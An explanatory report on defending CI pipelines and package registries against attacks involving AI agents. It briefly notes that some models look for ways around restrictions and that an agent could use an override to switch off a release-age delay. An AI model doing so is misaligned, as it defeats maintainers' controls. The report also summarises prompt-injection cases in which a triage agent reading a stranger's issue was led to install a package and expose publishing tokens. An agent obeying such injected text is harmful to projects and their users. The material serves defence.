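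GitHub has made a similar separation the default for code. Its checkout component copies a repository's files to the runner, and a version released in June 2026 blocks common ways of fetching a stranger's unreviewed code into a workflow with secrets (GitHub, 2026). According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), GitHub also applied the change to earlier versions, so it reaches projects that never update. The change does not block a stranger's text, which an agent can read without checking out any code.

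Dividing the work requires an extra job and somewhat reduces flexibility. If the labelling script has no command for closing an issue, the agent can't close one, even when it obviously should be closed.

### Network limits and logs

GitHub's runners can normally connect to any address on the internet. In March 2026 GitHub announced a firewall that would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so that even an intruder with full control of the machine could not change it. An organisation would first watch which sites its workflows use, then block the rest. InfoQ found in July that the firewall was still in technical preview and was recording outgoing traffic.

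A firewall might not have stopped the first step of Khan's attack on Cline, because the package in his test came from GitHub, which a workflow usually has to reach. The firewall would have made it harder to send the publishing tokens out of the nightly runner, though Guan got credentials past the Copilot agent's firewall by putting them in a pull request. Network limits work best for a job that needs to reach very few sites, such as a triage agent that only has to contact its model. For a job that builds software, somebody has to maintain a long list of allowed sites, and a missing entry can break the build.

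Logs help people find out what happened in an attack, though they don't prevent one. Khan noticed the strange failures in Cline's nightly releases because the workflow records were public. A full record of the triage agent's commands and cache entries might have shown how the thief obtained the npm token, which is still uncertain. GitHub's roadmap includes streaming workflow records to a company's own storage, where an agent on the runner wouldn't need write access.

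Logs need protection too, because stolen credentials can end up in them, as in one of Guan's tests.

### A triage job like Cline's, before and after

The table applies these controls to a job like Cline's. The redesign in the right-hand columns is hypothetical, because Cline removed its triage workflows instead of rebuilding them. Khan recommended several of the changes, including removing the agent's access to the shell and to both tools for changing files.

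| Part of the pipeline | Cline's setup | Tighter setup | Effect on the likely attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the agent | Any GitHub user | Any GitHub user, with a spending limit | None, because strangers need to be able to report bugs |
| Tools | Shell, file changes and web access | Reading the issue and searching older ones | The agent can't install a package |
| Credentials within the agent's reach | Claude API key and a GitHub credential that can write to issues | None | There is nothing useful to steal |
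| Cache | Shared with the nightly release | No access | The intruder can't reach the nightly release |
| Network | GitHub's default, which allows any site | Connection to the model only | Code on the runner can't contact the attacker |
| Result | Whatever the agent decides to post or run | A label and an issue number, which a script checks | The worst outcome is a wrong label |
| Nightly release | Loads cached files and holds tokens that can publish production versions | No cache, and a separate package name with its own credentials | A theft affects only people who test nightly versions |
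| Production release on npm | Approval that a stolen token can bypass | No stored tokens, and a maintainer approves each version on npm | A token thief can't publish |

Removing either the shell or the cache access would have blocked Khan's route. A project that makes both changes still has some protection if it gets one wrong or if a later agent update adds a tool that nobody notices.

The agent also needs an API key to contact its model. In Agentic Workflows, a proxy outside the agent's container adds the key to each request, so the agent never has access to it. An injection could still waste the project's money by giving the agent pointless work, which is the reason for the spending limit.

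### Trusted publishing

Cline's stolen npm token worked from any computer. Trusted publishing, available on npm since July 2025, replaces such tokens with a short-lived proof of which workflow is publishing. It works in five steps:

1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository and workflow.
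3. npm checks the signature and compares the statement with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow publishes the package. For public code built on GitHub or GitLab, npm also adds provenance, a signed record of where the package came from.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, specified the method, and PyPI also uses it. npm writes in its documentation that the credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". An intruder's code inside the release workflow could use them without extracting them, so keeping such code out is still important. npm's sample workflow turns off caching, with a comment never to use it in release builds.

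Trusted publishing works only on machines run by GitHub, GitLab or CircleCI, so a company that builds releases on its own runners has to publish another way. Even with trusted publishing, a project that installs private packages needs a token to download them, and npm advises limiting that token to read access.

### The flaw in abandoned repository names

In October 2026, researchers from Bloom Security published a way to release new versions of someone else's npm package without stealing a credential. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, as Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*.

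GitHub gives every repository a permanent number as well as an address. The identity token contained both, but npm checked only the address. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old address could become available. Anyone who registered it could add a workflow file with the expected name and receive a credential to publish the package.

The provenance record offered no protection because it would have been valid and would have shown the attacker's repository, which had the same address as the maintainer's old one.

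According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from the repository. The flaw therefore exposed only packages for which somebody had set up trusted publishing but never used it from that address. GitHub also retires the names of some heavily copied repositories when the owner's account disappears, and Bloom says it counted only addresses that an outsider could claim.

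The packages together had more than a million downloads a month, an average of fewer than 700 each. Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own, and Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the flaw against a real target.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and left six later messages unanswered. On 2 October GitHub announced that new trusted publishing configurations would expire after 48 hours unless the project used them to publish. The first release now ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. npm also stopped accepting identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments.

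Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether configurations that had published before the change had been tied to the permanent number. If The Hacker News is right about the first release, they already had that protection.

The flaw did not depend on AI, but Bloom argues that agents would spread the damage faster. It estimates from its data on dozens of organisations that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies.

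### Valid records on malicious packages

A more serious limit is that trusted publishing can work as designed and still let malware through. On 1 June 2026, somebody used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total.

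BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how the intruder put a fake release workflow on temporary branches of the repositories, where the rules that protected the main branch did not apply. npm accepted the releases and gave them valid provenance.

npm's settings for GitHub require the owner, the repository and the workflow's filename, but have no field for the branch. A maintainer can also name a GitHub environment, a set of rules that may require somebody's approval before a job runs. That field is optional. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

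The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland objects that trusted publishing checks who published a package but not whether they meant to. npm addresses this with staged publishing, in which the workflow uploads a new version but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The workflow can't use its credential to approve the version, so an agent on the runner can't release its own work.

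Since 3 September 2026, new npm trusted publishing configurations have allowed only staged releases unless the maintainer also permits direct ones, and a maintainer can't approve a version until npm has scanned it for malware. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends leaving direct publishing off.

The same update allows several configurations for one package, for example one for test versions and another for production, but npm accepts a release that matches any of them. If a project requires approval for production releases but lets its nightly workflow publish directly, an intruder in that workflow could probably publish a production version, because none of the listed settings restricts the workflow to test versions. Cline's nightly tokens also lacked this restriction. Publishing nightly versions under a separate package name, as Khan advises, is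 safer.

### GitHub's safeguards for agents

GitHub has built many of these controls into Agentic Workflows. By default, the agent runs in a container without secrets and can read from GitHub but not write to it. A firewall limits which sites the agent can reach. Separate containers hold the credentials for the model and other tools.

To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent files a request. After the agent finishes, other software checks the request against the project's limits on the type and number of changes, such as three pull requests per run. It also looks for credentials and unwanted content, and can remove web addresses. GitHub now lists a threat-detection step, which can block a result or send it for review. Custom steps that a project adds need a separate security check.

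GitHub published this design in March 2026, about four months before Noma disclosed GitLost. The design protects credentials well, but the GitLost agent leaked an ordinary private document through a comment it was supposed to write. A filter can recognise many credentials by their form, but the wording of a README may not show that it is confidential. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the similar point that the safeguards don't make an overly broad credential harmless. In March GitHub said it would add controls based on whether a repository is public and who wrote the text, which would address GitLost more directly.

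GitHub has also added a scan for AI applications to its code-scanning service, and says the scan checks pull requests for risks such as prompt injection. Projects have to turn it on separately from the general AI scan, which looks for problems such as third-party components without a fixed version. Such a scan may find a path from a stranger's text to a powerful tool before anyone merges the code, but it can't determine whether a model will follow instructions in that text.

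According to InfoQ, the changes GitHub applied automatically in 2026 were moderate, while the strongest ones, trusted publishing and staged publishing, remain optional and unevenly adopted. A small project with no security staff is therefore likely to get the cache rule and the safer checkout, but not the approval step.

### Official guidance and law

Most official advice on agents is voluntary. Work on agents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026, and another NIST centre published a concept paper in February on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. Neither document binds private companies. The US agency CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but its guidance to companies is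 also voluntary.

In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published a list of ten main risks for agentic applications. The first is attackers redirecting an agent's goal, and others include abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses and unexpected code execution. The Cline case involved all four. Companies can use the list as a checklist, and a customer may require it in a contract, but it has no legal force of its own.

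The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally binds manufacturers that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Under the text adopted in 2024, their reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours.

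An incident can count as severe if it could lead to malicious code running on users' systems, so a hijacked release may well qualify. Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose do not have to report incidents, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter obligations. The reporting rules don't cover how a company should restrict an agent. The Act's broader security requirements for products apply from December 2027.

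### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

An agent that can't run code, reach the internet or change anything is safe but may not be useful. GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from agents involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Its engineers found that a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and much else that is already on the runner. They gave the agent read-only access to most of the machine's files and hid selected parts, so they didn't have to duplicate everything inside the container.

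GitHub does not report how much the restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness, but the loss probably depends on the task. A triage agent needs little more than the issue and a list of labels. An agent that tries to reproduce a reported bug has to run code, possibly code the stranger supplied. It can keep its shell if the project gives it a temporary machine with no secrets, private files or shared cache.

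Tight limits can also cause trouble, since some models look for a way around a restriction when they can't finish a task. Clear instructions in the prompt made this much rarer in Anthropic's Siren tests but did not prevent it, so a project should also enforce the limits outside the model.

### Approvals that people don't read

The objection to human approval has stronger evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Code users paid less attention as permission requests increased, which is a problem for any control that relies on asking users frequent questions.

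Staged publishing requires a maintainer's approval only once per release. A library that releases twice a month would produce 24 requests a year, few enough that somebody might read them. A project with nightly releases would produce 365, and its maintainers would probably soon approve them out of habit. This is another reason to publish nightly versions as a separate package and require approval only for production releases.

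An approval request can also alert maintainers to an attack when nobody reviews the code. If Cline had allowed only staged releases and disabled its old tokens, an intruder in the nightly workflow could have queued version 2.3.0 but not released it. A maintainer would then have seen a production version that nobody on the team had started. To release it, the intruder would also have had to "complete a separate 2FA flow as a maintainer", as a commenter quoted by InfoQ points out.

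The approval step is much weaker when the intruder alters a release the team expects. The request arrives at the usual time with the usual version number, so the maintainer has to notice the change in the package itself. In version 2.3.0, that change was one script added to the manifest, which is easy to see by comparing it with the previous version. Malicious code inside thousands of lines of compiled JavaScript would be much harder to spot, and the maintainer would depend largely on npm's malware scan.

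## Checking packages before they are installed

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not catch an invented name once an attacker has registered it, though this check is the usual advice against slopsquatting.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) lists package names that models wrongly recommend. The developer Tim Schipper looked up four of them on PyPI on 2 September 2026 and found that all four existed (*Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, 2026).

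| Name | What PyPI has under it | What the developer probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A formatter for plain-text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDF files |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a running program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building applications with language models |
| `faiss` | A single release from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
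| `pil` | A package that has been dormant for years | `pillow` |

Schipper does not report malware in any of these packages, and at least three had their last release before coding assistants were common. His test therefore isn't evidence that attackers registered these names, but a malicious package would have passed the same check.

The check also raises false alarms. Schipper searched a month of his own agents' records and found 34 different package names in their install commands. The only one missing from the registries was a program he had written but never published. An early version of his search script also mistook three ordinary English words, including `both`, for package names, and the registries had a package for each.

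An existence check adds little even when it works, because the install command fails anyway if nobody has registered the name. Stronger controls have to check that the package is the intended one and that it is safe.

### Approved packages and lockfiles

A company can restrict developers and agents to packages that somebody has already approved. This usually requires an internal registry, a server that stores packages for the company's own use:

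1. The security team puts approved packages on the server.
2. It configures laptops and runners to download packages only from there, and blocks the public registries.
3. If an agent asks for a package that is not on the server, the installation fails, even if PyPI or npm has a package with that name.
4. The developer can then ask the security team to review the package and add it.

An internal registry that serves only approved packages stops any slopsquatted package that nobody has approved, however old it is. It fails if a reviewer approves the wrong package, or if an approved package later releases a malicious version and the registry accepts new versions automatically. Some internal registries instead fetch whatever a developer requests from the public registry and keep a copy. They keep a useful record of what people installed, but they don't stop unknown packages.

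The main drawback is the work. A new package may bring in hundreds of dependencies, each of which also needs approval.

Lockfiles require much less effort. A reviewer can compare the lockfile with its previous version and see any new package name, but the lockfile doesn't stop an agent from adding a slopsquatted package.

Python has been slower than JavaScript to agree on a common lockfile. According to InfoQ, only uv, a newer alternative to pip, could install packages from the standard format until pip 26.1 added experimental support in 2026.

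### Release-age delays

A release-age delay blocks a package version until a set time after its publication, in the hope that somebody will find any malware first. *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”* reports that the Python Package Index removes the vast majority of malicious uploads within hours.

The unauthorised Cline release, version 2.3.0, was the newest version for about eight hours before Cline replaced it. A computer set to wait one day before installing new releases would have kept installing an older version during that time, and would later have moved to a clean one. Delays would work less well if everybody relied on other users to discover malware first, but automated systems such as StepSecurity's can find it without users' help.

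A delay is weaker against slopsquatting than against hijacking. When an attacker hijacks a popular package, many people install the new version immediately and somebody is likely to notice. A slopsquatted package may have few users, and its owner can wait. If nobody reports it on the first day, a one-day delay has no further effect. The `tabula` package, last released in 2012, would pass a ten-year delay.

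The setting is also easy to get wrong. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina points out that npm counts the delay in days, while pnpm and Yarn, two other JavaScript package managers, count it in minutes. A developer who copies the number 7 from an npm project to a pnpm project gets a delay of seven minutes instead of a week.

Older software may ignore the setting. *This week in package management* (2026) describes how this contributed to the compromise of Nx Console, a code editor extension. A contributor had set a delay, but their version of pnpm was too old to recognise it and gave no warning. pnpm then installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The same article warns that attackers can often get past the delay in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, because they control the dates it relies on.

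An agent could also switch the delay off. *ARTIFACTORY*, a support page from JFrog, which sells internal registries, gives a command-line option that overrides npm's delay for a single installation. It also notes that npm may report only a general failure without mentioning the delay. An agent trying to get past an unexplained error might use the override, so a company that depends on the delay should also enforce it on its internal registry.

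### Install scripts

In July 2026, npm 12 stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains that, by default, npm also no longer fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories or other web addresses. This may hinder campaigns like PhantomRaven, whose packages fetched their malicious code from the attacker's website.

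The new rule also covers packages that contain a file named `binding.gyp`. npm used to start a build for these packages automatically, which could run code even when the package listed no install script. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) confirms that npm now blocks these builds. Socket reports that attackers had already used them to get past scanners that looked only for ordinary install scripts.

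When npm blocks a script, it prints a warning and completes the installation. A project can make a blocked script an error instead, which is safer on a runner where nobody reads the warnings.

| Package manager | Code during installation, by default | Release-age delay, by default |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocks dependencies' scripts | None, but available since February 2026 |
| pnpm 11 | Blocks dependencies' scripts | 24 hours |
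| pip 26.1 and later | May run build code if there is no prebuilt version | None, but available as an option |

pnpm adopted both protections before npm. Stéphane Robert's blog dates its block on scripts to January 2025 and its one-day delay to April 2026. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* gives the same reason for the delay as the Python article, that people usually find malware quickly.

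Users can now set the delay in pip as a number of days, according to the *Announcement* of version 26.1 from PyPA, the group that maintains pip. Since version 26.2, the delay also applies when pip installs from a lockfile. uv has a comparable setting called `exclude-newer`. Developers can also tell pip to accept only prebuilt packages.

Blocking install scripts would probably have made Cline's version 2.3.0 harmless on most machines, because the intruder had added only an install script. It offers less protection against a package whose main code is malicious, since an agent normally runs the program or its tests soon after installing the package. An agent may also be able to edit the project file that lists permitted scripts, so changes to that list need the same review as a new package.

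### Reviewing new dependencies

A person can check whether a package is the one the project needs, which none of these settings does. Someone who looked up the install command in each project's official documentation would have noticed all four wrong names in Schipper's test. This is a better check than whether a package looks respectable, though the faulty llms.txt files show that official documentation can also be wrong.

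Dustin Kirkland of Chainguard, which sells vetted open-source software, argues in ITPro's *‘Slopsquatting’ is a new risk for vibe coding developers* that AI is beginning to produce more code than even the most productive maintainers can review. He expects automated checks of a package's age, author and popularity to make successful attacks rare. These checks can catch a package uploaded yesterday, but an old package passes the age check, and an attacker can raise a download count with a simple script.

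Reviewing only new packages is much less work than reviewing all the code. Schipper's records contain 34 package names, fewer than two per working day, and he had presumably used many of them before. He is only one developer, but a team could probably review a similar number per person.

When an agent adds a package and opens a pull request, the project's workflow usually installs the package and runs the tests before anyone reviews the change. A reviewer who later rejects the package keeps it out of the main version of the code, but it has already run on the runner, and perhaps on the agent's own machine. Reviewers therefore have to approve a package before it is first installed, or the first installation has to happen on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

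### What the registries do

Registries can prevent some slopsquatting by refusing to register a name. PyPI has a list of prohibited names. It also normalises names, treating capital and small letters as the same and ignoring the difference between hyphens, underscores and dots. Since `scikit-image` exists, nobody else can register `Scikit_Image`. According to Aikido, npm rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, but invented names often look quite different from any real package.

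Churilov's disclosure in April 2026 provided a rough test of these rules. PyPI's rules still left 41 of the Python names open to outsiders, though its security staff did not tell Churilov which ones. Socket ruled out six of the 18 npm names: four used Ember's reserved prefix, one belonged to an existing package, and one was an npm security placeholder. Both counts are based on his earlier, uncorrected list.

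The placeholders that npm leaves after removing malware stop other attackers from registering the same names. But a placeholder still passes an existence check, so the developer may not realise that the model suggested the wrong name. Churilov also found 15 npm names whose packages had been unpublished without a placeholder. Two of those packages had malware records.

Since July 2026, npm has also scanned new packages before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for human review. This should catch some slopsquatted packages on the first day, but a scanner can miss malware that is new or well hidden. A malware scan also gives npm no reason to block a harmless package with a misleading name.

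Measures against stolen accounts do not stop slopsquatters, because they use their own accounts. For example, InfoQ reports that npm now prevents important accounts from making changes for 72 hours after their email address changes. A slopsquatter can even use trusted publishing to give the malicious package a valid record of its origin.

Registries could do more by reserving the names that models invent most often. Even a short list would cover a large share of the mistakes, because the names invented by all five models Churilov tested come up so often. Someone would have to update the list as models change, and the registry would have to avoid blocking names that real projects might want. The registry would also need a way to receive reports. Churilov reported the npm names to Socket because npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside messages, and its support site sent him to a bug-bounty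 programme that did not suit his findings.

### PackMonitor

A model's developers can also try to stop it from inventing package names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest method, a program that controls what the model can write after `pip install`.

PackMonitor intervenes only when the model begins an install command inside a block of code. It then compares the unfinished package name with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI and sets the probability of any next fragment that couldn't lead to a listed name to zero. If the model has written `num`, for example, it may continue with `py` or `ba`, because `numpy` and `numba` are on the list. The model can end the name only when it matches a full name on the list.

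Liu and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Without PackMonitor, 3.25% to 8.39% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. PackMonitor reduced that rate to zero for every model, but answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of at most about 0.6 seconds.

Other methods did less well. DeepSeek-Coder had the highest rate of invented packages, and giving it a selection of real package names reduced that rate from 8.39% to 5.77%. Asking it to check its own answer reduced the rate only to 7.55%. In a separate comparison, training the model on answers without invented packages reduced its rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor did not change that score.

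The result is zero by design, since the model cannot write a name that is not on the list. But when the model is about to invent a name, PackMonitor makes it write a real one instead, which may be unrelated to the task. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and the coding test is of little help here because it consists mainly of short functions that need no outside packages.

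Once an attacker's package is on the list, its name is also permitted. A company could avoid this by using its own list of approved packages, which the design allows. However, the tested version covers only pip commands in chat answers, not files that list a project's dependencies or agents working through a whole task. It also needs direct control over how the model selects text, which customers of commercial models often don't have.

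### Adaptive unlearning

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, change the model itself, so nothing has to monitor it afterwards. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a set of programming tasks and lists the packages it would use.
2. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Further training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. It also keeps the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
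4. When a task no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it so that the training doesn't depend on one particular wording.

The researchers tried this on two DeepSeek-Coder models, using tasks that they had chosen because they produced many inventions.

| Model | Invented packages before | Invented packages after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
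|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 66.98% | 68.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4% | 73.17% |

Both parts of the training mattered for the smaller model. Only encouraging real names or only discouraging invented ones left the rate of invented names at about 12%. For the larger model, discouraging invented names produced almost all of the improvement, and the complete method lowered its coding score by about four points.

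It is less clear how well the effect carries over to other tasks. The training used only 20 tasks, and the 40 test prompts were new wordings of the same tasks. The results are good evidence that the model did not just memorise the wording, but developers will usually ask about tasks outside those 20.

Adaptive unlearning can also make slopsquatting worse. The training treats any name on PyPI's list as correct, so if an attacker registers an invented name before somebody saves that list, the training will encourage the model to recommend the attacker's package. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and warn that the process would not reveal it. Registrations of invented names are rare, but an attacker who knew about the training could choose the names that matter most.

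They recommend checking the saved list for such packages first. Using an older list would also exclude recent attacks, but it would teach the model to avoid real packages newer than the list.

### Detectors that use a package's record

A detector examines code after a model has written it. Unlike an existence check, it can also use a package's registry record, including its age, author and number of releases.

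Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each suspicious package a probability of being invented or malicious. A name that is not on PyPI gets about 0.98. A package registered in the past 180 days with no author listed gets 0.30. The 0.30 is the researchers' own estimate, which they treat as if they had already seen ten such packages and three were bad. Each package that a person reviews then updates the count. After one false alarm the estimate falls to three in 11, or 0.27, and after 20 false alarms it falls to three in 30, or 0.10.

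They tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. The models invented no packages in the 1,134 pieces that came from realistic programming tasks. Churilov found that 2% to 3% of answers contained at least one invented package. The difference is probably because the realistic tasks mostly involved well-known libraries.

The other 600 pieces of code came from prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. For this code, the package records produced ten warnings that an existence check would have missed. All ten concerned two real packages, and each got a probability of about 0.30. A pipeline that blocks anything above 0.5 would let both packages through, so the warnings are useful only if a person looks at them. The researchers do not claim that either package is malicious. The models had not invented the packages, because the prompts had named them.

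This detector would not warn about `tabula` or any other old package, because all its rules about package records apply only to recent registrations.

The detector by Raj and Sahu has two layers. The first checks whether the package exists on PyPI. If it does, the second applies a classifier, a program trained on examples, to the package's name and record. When the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and if it still fails, a larger model takes over.

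The researchers wrote 300 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a laptop. The detector accepted the model's first answer for 186 of them, a retry for another 28, and the larger model's answer for 14 more, for a total of 228 (76%). Even after a retry, the small model failed in 0% to 10% of cases on routine tasks and in 40% to 73% on prompts meant to tempt it into inventing a package.

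Ten of the tempting prompts asked for a made-up package by name. The model used the exact name only once. In three cases it switched to a similar suspicious name, and in the other six it suggested real packages.

Half of the 179 packages that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged were already on PyPI. Schipper took this as evidence that an existence check misses half the problem, but some of these flags were probably false alarms about correct code. The detector takes names from import statements as well as install commands, and many of the flagged names, such as `PIL` for Pillow, are correct in an import statement. Six names of this kind, including the four that Schipper looked up, account for 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages. False alarms of this kind also made Churilov's earlier rates too high.

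The failure rates have the same weakness, because they count everything the detector flagged. In an early version, the small model was recorded as failing on 79% of prompts. The rate fell to about 30% largely because the researchers stopped the detector from mistaking ordinary words and correct imports for invented packages.

An attacker could probably get past the classifier as well. It relies mainly on whether PyPI lists a maintainer and a GitHub link, and a simple rule based on those two facts did equally well. Anyone who registers a package can add a GitHub link. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they did not test such an attack.

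Consulting a larger model helped little. It also failed on 71 of the 85 prompts that the small model passed to it. Both are Llama models, and the researchers suggest using one from another company. That may work better, but Churilov's five models came from four companies and all invented some of the same names.

### Who should decide

A model's makers are best placed to reduce how often it invents package names. They control how the model generates text, so methods like PackMonitor may be practical for them. But they can't know who will register a name after the model's release.

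A registry can block a name or remove malware for everybody at once, including people who have never heard of slopsquatting, but it cannot check which package a particular developer meant to install. PyPI has no reason to remove `tabula`, for example, because it is a legitimate package with a confusing name.

The developer usually knows what the project needs, so the developer should choose the package. But an agent may install something while the developer is away, or change a setting meant to prevent this. In a company, the security team should set the rules for new packages and enforce them somewhere the agent cannot change, such as the internal registry. The team doesn't have to choose every package itself, and developers are more likely to look for a way around the rules if each request takes a week.

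Volunteers and small companies often have no security team, so they depend more on their package manager's default settings. By default, pnpm 11 doesn't install a package until a day after its publication. With npm 12, users can install a package as soon as it passes npm's scan, often within minutes of publication.
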